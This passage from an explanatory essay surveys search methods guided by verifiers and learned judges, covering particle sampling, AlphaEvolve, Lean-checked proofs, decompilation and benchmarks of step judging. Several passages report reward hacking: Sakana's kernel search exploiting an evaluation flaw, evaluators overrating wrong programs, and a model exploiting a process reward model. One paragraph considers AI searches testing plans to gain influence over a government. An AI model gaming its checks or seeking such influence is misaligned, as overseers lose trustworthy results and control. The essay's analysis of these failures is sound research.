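Rollouts require a lot of text. A search with 30 steps, 16 candidates per step and eight rollouts per candidate generates 480 steps of text for the candidates and about 55,700 for the rollouts. The same amount of text would be enough for about 1,850 independent attempts at the whole problem.

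Rollouts also have a more basic weakness when answers are either right or wrong. Once a rollout succeeds, the search has an answer and can stop. Until then, every candidate scores zero, so the scores give almost no help in choosing which to keep. Rollouts are more useful when finished work can be partly successful, or when their results are used to train a judge for other problems. Even perfectly accurate rollout scores can mislead a beam search, as the 20-digit string example showed.

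### Sampling instead of keeping the top scorers

Particle methods still use the judge but rely on it less. They keep a group of partial solutions, called particles, and have the model extend each one by a step. They then draw the next group from these at random, with probabilities that depend on the new scores. High-scoring particles are usually copied and low-scoring ones usually dropped, though some low-scoring ones survive.

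Suppose a viable candidate scores 0.3 and a wrong one scores 0.9. A greedy search always discards the viable one, while four random draws weighted by score include it at least once 68% of the time. If there are 15 wrong candidates scoring 0.9, that falls to 8%. Random selection works best when there are many draws or few high-scoring wrong candidates.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that a particle method can approach the target distribution even if its scores are accurate only on average. Because the particles can run in parallel, the running time grows in proportion to the output's length, while VGB's grows at least with the square of the length. But the number of particles required for the guarantee also grows with the square of the length. For 30 steps, perfect scores and a target that makes some steps 16 times more likely, the formula requires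 1.4 million particles to bring the total variation distance below 0.1. They also proved that any method of this type that never looks ahead needs more particles as outputs get longer, although the minimum they found grows very slowly.

Practical results are better than the formula suggests. With only 32 particles, the method beat best-of-32 on most MATH-500 problems, which extends the finding in *Rollout Roulette* (2025) that particle methods did better on average. However, more accurate PRM scores didn't go with higher accuracy, and often went with lower accuracy. Golowich and colleagues conclude that their theory predicts how closely a search matches the target distribution but not how many problems it solves.

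Sampling can't correct for a judge that consistently scores the wrong approach higher. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that samples solutions in proportion to their scores and then takes a vote. One test question concerned guide words, which show the alphabetical range of a dictionary page. The judge gave higher scores to solutions based on related word meanings. The guided search gave the wrong answer, although an ordinary vote had given the right one.

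### Starting again after a failure

With a reliable final check, the simplest remedy is to repeat the whole search until it succeeds. This is practical only for short tasks, because errors compound with each step. If each step reduces a search's chance of success by 5%, success takes about five searches on average for a 30-step task, 170 for a 100-step task and 4.8 million for a 300-step task.

On short outputs, repeating complete attempts until one succeeds can compete with backtracking. Rohatgi and colleagues took 12 openings for their bracket task that the base policy completed correctly only 1% to 10% of the time. Repeated attempts took an average of 276 to 981 steps, depending on the opening, and VGB took 315 to 508. VGB took fewer steps on ten of the 12 openings, but the difference was less than threefold.

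These calculations assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. Restarting doesn't help a greedy search whose judge has a fixed bias against a necessary technique, unless some attempts choose steps without using the judge's scores, for example at random.

### When more computation can't help

Whether extra computation can overcome scoring errors depends mainly on whether the scores still contain information about the next choice. Even a fixed bias merely slows VGB down, as long as it never changes a score by more than a constant factor. But Rohatgi and colleagues proved that accuracy by several other measures, including some that ordinary training tends to improve, is not enough for any efficient search to work.

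In one example, the only correct output is a particular string of binary digits. Suppose the string has 40 digits, and the judge scores every partial string as zero through the first 20 digits, then gives exact values. The true values at the start are so small that the judge is never wrong by more than one in a million. But the search has no guidance for the first 20 digits, so it has to try about a million openings, even with an exact check of the final output. With 80 digits and the first 40 scored as zero, it would have to try about a trillion.

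A second example shows that a judge can be accurate on the base policy's outputs and still fail to guide a search. Suppose half of the target's probability belongs to one string that starts with 20 zeros and continues with 20 particular digits. The judge is accurate for the first 20 digits but has no information about the last 20. The base policy writes 20 zeros only once in a million attempts, so the judge's errors barely affect its average accuracy on the policy's outputs. A search that follows the scores will reach the 20 zeros and then have to guess the remaining digits. Developers usually train judges on the base policy's outputs, so they could easily miss this failure.

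The guarantees hold again if the errors are small compared with the base policy's overall success rate on the problem. Adding a small constant to every score then restores the weaker guarantee. But if the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the judge's errors must also be around one in a million.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on whether they stay bounded over the whole output or build up at every step. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies scores that may differ from the average score of their continuations by a factor of up to 1 + ε at each step. These differences can multiply over T steps, and in the worst case any method then needs computation that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 300 steps, that factor is about 7 if ε is 1% and about 190 million if ε is 10%. Reducing a judge's errors can therefore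 make a long search practical even if some errors remain.

The optimist's calculation of compounding losses therefore doesn't apply to every search. With enough computation and a reliable final check, a search can often succeed even if the judge's scores are noisy, slightly biased or a step late. The argument is much stronger when the judge's scores don't reflect progress for several steps in a row. If the base policy writes each necessary block one time in 16, a single block without useful scores multiplies the computation needed by about 16, and five in a row multiply it by about a million.

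## Does it help to run or machine-check intermediate results?

Running a program or machine-checking a proof replaces a prediction about the work with an observation of it. Many of the best-known AI searches of 2025 and 2026 relied on scores of this kind, called execution feedback. In some tasks this feedback removes the need to judge unfinished work, but in others it confirms only that the work so far contains no mistakes and doesn't show whether it will lead to a solution.

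### Why a measurement is different

A learned judge generalises from its training examples, so its errors tend to grow as a search moves away from them. A timer doesn't rely on training examples. If a sorting program takes two seconds, a timer will show about two seconds, even if the program is unlike anything a person has written.

Averaging repeated measurements also reduces noise. Timings vary from run to run, for example because other programs share the machine. If the variations are independent, the average of k runs has a typical error √k times smaller than a single run. In the earlier example of one viable candidate and 15 rivals, noise made a greedy search choose wrongly 41% of the time. Averaging four measurements of every candidate would cut that to about 2.5%, and averaging 16 would cut it to about one in ten million. Asking a learned judge the same question 16 times would help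 much less, because any fixed bias would affect all 16 answers.

Tests can have fixed biases too. A timer that stops before the program has finished will do so every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the fault. Unusual programs don't make the fault any worse, but a longer search is more likely to encounter it.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Evolutionary program search can make full use of execution feedback because every draft is a complete program. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its user describes a problem, supplies a working but usually naive program, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The system then runs the evolutionary loop described earlier, using a language model to rewrite programs from a database. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026),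 AlphaEvolve compiles and runs every new program and adds only the highest-scoring correct ones to the database.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) shows how simple the scoring can be. The task is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern. Suppose the grid is 3 × 3 and the forbidden pattern is four 1s at the corners of a rectangle. The rows 110, 011 and 101 contain six 1s and no such rectangle, but a seventh 1 anywhere would create one. A computer can instantly count the 1s and check every rectangle. The score is also graded, so a grid with five 1s counts as progress over one with four.

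AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). Google has also used it to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits in AI chips and train language models more efficiently (*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves, so that one compute-heavy proposal from the language model could direct a large amount of lighter computation.

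AlphaEvolve's rounds are hard to count because it tests many proposals in parallel and adds them to the database as they finish. Novikov and colleagues, who built it, wrote that thousands of language-model samples could be enough, while DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch used millions. Most proposals fail, so the chain of improvements that leads to a winning program has fewer steps than the number of samples.

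Exact scores don't guarantee success. Only 4 of 140 runs found FunSearch's main result, a large cap set (a set of points with no three in a line), according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026). But an exact final score makes it practical to keep trying. At that success rate, 100 independent runs have a 94% chance of at least one success.

The highest-scoring program may still not be the best one to improve further. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps the best program of each of several kinds, such as short and long ones, and evolves several populations separately.

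Simpler methods can be enough when the score is exact and graded. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that keeps the best program so far and asks a language model for one change at a time. The script broke ten records on Packomania, a public list of the densest known ways to pack circles, for $28. It can discard any change that makes the program worse, so a bad proposal wastes only one model call. Losses therefore don't compound as they can in a greedy search through partial solutions, although the script can still get stuck.

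In AlphaEvolve, people write the rules of the search in advance. *AgentDiscover* (October 2026) lets an agent run the search, while a verifier still scores the results. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) uses agents that persist through the search and design and run their own experiments. This gives the model more control over which ideas to develop further, so the search again depends on the kind of judgement that the evaluator had made unnecessary.

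### Certifying a step and judging its promise

Proof checkers provide another kind of execution feedback. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel can verify a lemma, or intermediate result, before the rest of the proof exists, but it can't determine whether the lemma will help prove the theorem.

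Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A search might replace this with two smaller goals, proving that n² is always even and that n is always even. Lean would certify the replacement, because the sum of two even numbers is even. But both smaller claims are false when n is odd, so the proof can't be completed this way. A better step rewrites n² + n as n(n + 1), the product of two neighbouring numbers, one of which must be even. Lean would accept either step, so choosing between them still requires judging which unfinished proof can be completed.

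Counting certified lemmas doesn't help either, because a search could keep proving correct lemmas that are irrelevant to the problem, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6.

The checker makes a poor choice less harmful by rejecting false steps, which would invalidate everything built on them. The search can ignore a lemma that is true but useless, and it can return to the original goal if a replacement fails. Most errors therefore become false continuations, which added work without losing solutions in the experiments of Phua and colleagues. The added work can still be prohibitive. If each of 12 stages offers ten correct lemmas and only one of them leads to the theorem, there are a trillion routes to try.

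AI systems have nevertheless found new results this way. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that searches for proofs and checks its reasoning by computer, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to *AI又双叒攻克数学了？* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Qilu Yidian.

Some tasks allow both kinds of check. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the new algorithms were up to 290 times more efficient and that the agents proved them correct in Lean. An algorithm's resource use can provide a graded score, while the proof rules out efficient algorithms that give wrong answers.

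### How agents found the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest publicly documented search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, because the fluid's speed can then grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

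After the agents found the proof, translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, so the complete formal check couldn't have guided the search. The agents could run code as they worked, but OpenAI did not report how often they did so to test intermediate results.

People made several of the major decisions about direction. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.

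Models also influenced the direction. The staff had encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. OpenAI has not said how Codex decided which insights were useful, how the agents chose among their own ideas, or how many approaches they abandoned.

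The clearest signal in the public record came from a finished result, the Euler solution. It completely solved a simpler problem, so the staff had to judge only whether the method would carry over to the harder one, rather than estimate the value of half a proof. They also had an unusual hint, since they began the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, the set of famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes.

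This is strong evidence that a long search can succeed without an exact score for every intermediate idea, but it gives little information about how often such searches succeed. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and more than half of the project's 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The only other solution it announced from the project was to the Euler problem.

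### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. The account covers about six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the full proof on November 16.

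Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he looked for a situation in the real problem where they might also apply. He writes that he guided the work there and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested how many times to repeat a central construction, a choice Alpöge found astonishing. As with Navier–Stokes, success on a simpler problem guided the search.

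Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof without this guidance. An earlier Anthropic search suggests that models can sometimes manage with much less guidance. Claude raised a lower bound related to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic reports that the person running the search mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Copies of the model reviewed one another's proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. But improving a bound is a more forgiving task than proving the hypothesis, because any increase counts as a result.

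Alpöge has published a rough timeline, not a record of every approach that he and Claude considered and dropped. Readers can't tell from it how often Claude judged a direction correctly, or how much of the judging Alpöge did.

The checking is much better documented. The proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled and was accepted by Lean's kernel, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and results behind the main theorems. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which the checkers also accepted.

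The short version shows that a proof step can be correct without being useful. Lean's kernel had certified every step of the long version, including the many that the proof didn't need. Part of the reduction in length comes from layout, but even a more readable edition has only 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of the original.

A checker also can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. Two of the statements about related functions need a strict inequality, because without it they would wrongly include known zeros outside the region that the hypothesis is about. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge used a statement of the original hypothesis that specialists had already examined, and two separate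 tools confirmed that the proof proved exactly that statement.

### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Partial progress is easiest to measure when a long task splits into parts that a computer can check separately. Matching decompilation of video games is an example. Studios usually release a game only as machine code, compiled from human-readable source code. Hobbyists reconstruct the source code one function at a time, compile each function the way the studio did, and compare the result with the original machine code. If the two are identical, that function is done.

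Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes how the website decomp.dev, which opened in 2024, displayed the progress of these projects as bars. The bars measure real progress because a matched function usually stays matched while work continues on the rest. The chances of success don't multiply across the task as they do in a proof that nobody can check until the end. In the earlier ten-block example, an exact test of each block would let a search succeed after trying about 160 blocks instead of about 1.1 trillion complete outputs.

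Decompiling a game used to take many specialists years of working together, according to *Le site « decomp.dev » dédié à la rétro-ingénierie des jeux*. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now does it trivially. In October 2026, the creator of decomp.dev announced that the site's public index would close, saying that misuse, especially with AI, had broken the community side of the projects.

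Even this score has limits. A function may match in 95% of its bytes and still need a complete rewrite to fix the rest. A perfect match also doesn't guarantee readable source code, because the comparison doesn't reward clear names or sensible structure.

### Tests that give no early signal

Many tests give no credit for partial work. Suppose a software repair requires the right change in each of four files, the model gets each change right one time in ten, and the test fails until all four are right. The model then succeeds about once in 10,000 complete attempts, and you can't tell from a failed test which files are already correct. With a separate test for each file, about 40 tries would be enough.

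Programmers can often write separate tests for the parts of a program. But someone first has to decide which parts the finished program needs, just as a mathematician has to decide which lemmas to prove. If a model chooses badly, it can pass many small tests and still end up with nothing useful.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A set of tests usually covers only some of the inputs that a program could receive. In 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that sampling more attempts can't make up for the gaps. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. If right attempts always pass, the share of passing attempts that are right is

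p/(p + f),

however many attempts the model makes. With p at 50% and f at 0.5%, 99% of the passing attempts are right. With p at 0.1% and the same f, only 17% are. The gaps therefore matter most on hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models wrote more programs that passed wrongly, and concluded that no amount of resampling would bring a weak model level with a sufficiently strong one.

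Such gaps are more dangerous in a search that runs for many rounds, because it keeps and develops whatever scores well. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. It reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. Timing the kernels again with the same evaluation code would have produced the same false speed-ups.

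AlphaEvolve has the same weakness. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use the system, describes cases where the evaluator wrongly gave high scores to programs because they returned an unexpected type of data.

A search can also fit its test too closely even when the code has no bugs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. The designs grew steadily more complicated, but their scores improved less on separate test data than during the search. The evaluator had scored each probe correctly, but on a limited set of examples.

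Learned judges can also be exploited, but a faulty test is often easier to repair. Once Sakana's engineers knew about the flaw, they could correct the evaluation code and rerun the stored kernels. Correcting a learned judge usually means collecting new labels and retraining it, which is not guaranteed to remove the error.

### Which tasks offer cheap checks

The time each check takes limits how many rounds a search can run. A search with 16 candidates in each of 30 rounds makes 480 checks. At one second per check, they take eight minutes on a single machine. If each check takes a week, the search takes at least 30 weeks, even if all 16 candidates in a round are checked at the same time. If each check takes a year, the search takes at least 30 years.

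| Task | Typical time per check | Useful score for partial work? | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Seconds to hours | Yes, every draft can run | Inputs outside the tests |
| Matching decompilation | Seconds | Yes, function by function | Readability |
| Formal proof | Seconds to hours | For correctness, not for promise | Whether the statement is the intended one |
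| Controlling a robot in a simulator | Seconds to minutes | Usually | Differences between the simulator and the world |
| Treating a disease | Months to years | Sometimes, from early signs | Rare or late side effects |
| Changing a national policy | Years | Rarely | What would have happened otherwise |

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack evaluators that are easy to run, clear and low in noise. Repetition is also harder in these fields. For example, a researcher can't introduce the same policy 16 times in the same country the way they can time the same program 16 times on the same machine. A simulator makes repetition easier but introduces a fixed bias wherever it differs from reality.

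Harmful tasks can also be easy to check. An attacker can test a break-in on a copy of the target's software and know within minutes whether it worked. AI development also has many measurable goals, such as lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, although a full-size training run is an expensive test and small runs don't always predict its result. After the Riemann proof, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks such skill might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

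The optimist's argument applies best to plans that depend on how people react over a long time, such as gaining influence over a government. A search can't test such a plan on the real officials, because each attempt would change what they know and might put them on guard. It could test the plan on simulated officials, but a language model would probably have to play them, so the search would again depend on a learned judge.

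## Do stronger models judge unfinished work reliably?

When no program or proof checker can test unfinished work, a search must rely on a learned judge. People who worry about search argue that results from small, older judges are a poor guide to stronger ones, because judging improves with general ability. A model that can prove theorems can usually recognise a promising start to a proof. It can reason at length before scoring, and run code or look up a result when a score is uncertain. Reasoning models already detect and abandon failing approaches within a single output, so a search might not need a separate scorer.

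There is good evidence that models are getting better at several kinds of judgement. But search requires predicting which of several unfinished attempts at the same task will succeed, and most tests measure an easier skill.

### Finding mistakes in mathematics

ProcessBench, a widely used test of step-by-step judging, contains solutions to mathematics problems from four sources of increasing difficulty. The judge must identify the first wrong step in each solution, or recognise that there isn't one. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared judges of several generations with their own PRM, also called GPRM.

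| Judge | F1, easiest problems | F1, hardest problems | First error found, hardest problems | Correct solutions accepted, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (an early PRM) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 52.2 | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (an early reasoning model) | 88.0 | 61.3 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 74.7 | 75.3 | 72.5% | 78.3% |
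| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model released in 2024, scores highest. The comparison is from November 2026 but includes no recent frontier model, and today's models would very probably score higher. This is the pattern we would expect if the rejoinder is right.

On the hardest problems, o1-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions and located the first error in about three-quarters of the flawed ones. A search that used it only to reject mistakes would therefore keep about 92% of correct solutions to the end. However, o1-mini read each whole solution, including steps that a search wouldn't have written yet.

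Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that their judge put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when the later steps were hidden, but in only 15.7% when they were visible. The judge improved largely because it stopped penalising odd-looking detours that later proved necessary. To use this advantage in a step-by-step search, the model must first complete every candidate, which brings back much of the computation that rollouts require.

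Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that some errors can't be detected from the earlier steps alone. For example, a proof might begin "suppose n is even", which is a legitimate first case and leads to an error only if the next step draws a conclusion about every n. They prove that no method that checks each step only against what came before can always locate such errors. This limit matters less for a search, because if the next step doesn't exist yet, the model can still write a valid one.

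A higher ProcessBench score doesn't always make a judge more useful. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) used various PRMs to choose the best of eight finished solutions. Math-Shepherd and a PRM trained on PRM800K both averaged 60.4% accuracy, although their average F1 scores on ProcessBench are 31.5 and 56.5, respectively.

They also used a PRM with 14 billion parameters to guide a tree search. With generators of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the search beat a majority vote by 6.9 and 4.4 percentage points. The search did worse with larger generators of up to 14 billion parameters. This may be because a judge has to be much stronger than the generator to improve its work. If so, better judges won't help much when generators improve at the same rate. But the larger generators also had less to gain, because a majority vote among their answers was already accurate.

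A judge that scores ordinary solutions well can also fail when a model is optimised against it. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from a PRM trained on human labels. The model learned to exploit the PRM almost immediately, and training collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds. With a PRM of the same design trained without labels, training lasted for the whole run. Training applies far more optimisation pressure than choosing among a few dozen candidates, but both favour outputs that the judge overrates.

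Reasoning also helps models judge agents' work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of steps correctly when it reasoned first, and the best open-weight model judged 68.5% correctly. Letting Qwen3-8B reason raised its accuracy by 6.1 points. Nearly every model was worse at locating the first error on harder tasks, and the drop was largest for weaker models.

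### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

Li and colleagues found in *Last Step Matters* that agents' confidence predicted success poorly until they had finished. But those agents had not been specifically trained to predict their own success. Two papers from October 2026 show that such training works and where it falls short.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at every step, its chance of eventually completing the task. If the agent states a probability c, it earns a reward of

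1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30% and only 0.43 by stating 90%.

The training used recorded runs of household chores, text adventures and online shopping. The AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from close to 0.5, the level of guessing, to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output did better in two of the three environments:

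| Environment | Before training | After training | Steps and length only | After training, with their effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text adventures | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The number of steps is probably informative because a run ends once the agent succeeds, so late steps come mostly from failing runs. The last column shows that the trained agent had also learned something beyond the number of steps. When Hathidara trained a live agent, it learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. A search needs to tell successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task. This was harder, although some early signal appeared in the text adventures.

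Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) worked on this harder problem in *Divergent Paths*. They converted each agent action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small model called Precog-RM to separate successful from failed runs at the same task. For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few finished runs with known outcomes, and it predicts success if a run resembles the successes more than the failures.

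With about 33 labelled runs per task, its AUROC on complete runs was between 0.78 and 0.95 across three benchmarks and three agent models. Another version makes predictions during a run. Gill and colleagues used it to end runs early while training an agent by reinforcement learning, which cut the computation for training by up to 47.3% with little change in the agent's performance.

This method could help a search that has already solved a task several times to solve it more often or more efficiently. It offers little help on tasks the base policy almost never completes, because there are no successful runs to compare with. Gill and colleagues excluded tasks on which ten trial runs had all succeeded or all failed.

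The results also vary with the kind of work. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods of detecting failure, both during a run and afterwards. The best early-warning method had an average AUROC of 0.82 for software repair but only 0.65 for customer service. Even after customer-service runs had finished, the best method reached only 0.67. In a separate test on 126 failed runs, the best method identified the step that caused the failure 45% of the time. So poor detection during a run doesn't always mean the missing steps are the problem, since the same methods may also struggle with finished work.

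### Knowing how far a task has progressed

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents have a more basic ability, reporting what stage their task has reached. Their main test used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with telecom or retail problems. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels to show whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partly finished or finished. The researchers found the right label by replaying the conversation and checking the simulated system's state. If the agent had not yet changed anything, they accepted either of the first two labels.

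The table gives the share of correct labels on the telecom tasks. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a second count, made after removing the extra formatting these models put around their replies. In the strict count, which left the formatting in, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage.

| Model | Before acting | Partly finished | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
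| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were reliable at the beginning and end of a task but almost always wrong in between. Among the five systems that did worst in the middle, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there placed the task at a stage before any action, and the rest marked it as finished. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in the middle but was late in labelling the task as finished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better in the middle, with 74% or more correct, than at the end, with 64% or less.

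Some of the errors at the end may reflect a different reading of the label. Agents were less likely to report that they had finished when the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved, or when they had handed the customer over to a person. The improvement in the middle also has more than one possible cause, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave their answers without separate reasoning.

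Wang, Wang and Wu then built a more controlled test called StageIF, with 12 tasks in scheduling and customer support. They wrote the history of each conversation in advance, so every model faced the same situation at the same point. Six of the seven systems in the main comparison gave correct reports 29 to 89 percentage points less often during the task than at the end. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

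Only a minority of these failures were wrong judgements. The models often left out the report or took the next action instead. Telling them the true stage barely narrowed the gap, so following the instruction to report must account for much of the difficulty. Reports also changed while the task's progress stayed the same. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% after the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system.

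Naming a stage is easier than predicting success. An agent can correctly report that it is halfway through a task even if an early mistake has made success impossible. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in the middle is therefore weak evidence that it could guide a search. But mislabelling the stage doesn't always ruin a search. In one run, GPT-5.5 got both of its labels in the middle wrong and still completed the task. If a judge places every candidate one stage too early, their order doesn't change.

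### Forecasting events and judging research

Forecasting contests test a skill closer to judging unfinished work, because the outcome is undecided when the forecaster states a probability. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better. On ForecastBench, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records, some models had probably matched those people by July 2026.

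This is some of the best evidence for the rejoinder, since it shows rapid progress in predicting uncertain outcomes, not just in finding errors. But a team that matches professionals may still be inaccurate in absolute terms. A search also acts on the highest forecast, which gives extra influence to forecasts that happen to be too high, and the contest has no such step. Combining more judges didn't help by itself. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, much worse than the ten best.

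AI research tasks are more comparable to long, open-ended searches. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results. A model counts as twice as good as an expert if it reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computation. By this measure, the best models have doubled in ability about every three months since December 2025, a rate of sixteenfold a year, compared with every 14 months before that. However, the models could learn from each experiment's results, so this is partly a test of how well they use execution feedback.

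Judging proposals before anyone runs an experiment seems much harder for models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

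With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the August result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The November results don't show that newer models are worse, but they also give no sign of the improvement predicted in the rejoinder. The answers counted as correct in this test are expert opinions, so a model could disagree with them and still be right about which research would succeed.

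Models also show weak judgement in practical work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%.

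If the two sets of scores are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a great deal in one update. But the models still relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. A search that used such a model as its judge might keep developing a mediocre draft after a better one had appeared.

### Search inside a single output

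A reasoning model can do a kind of sequential search without an outside scorer. It tries an approach, finds a contradiction, and writes that it will try something else. The abandoned work remains in the text, so the model can return to it. Dropping a good idea therefore does less harm than in beam search, which deletes it.

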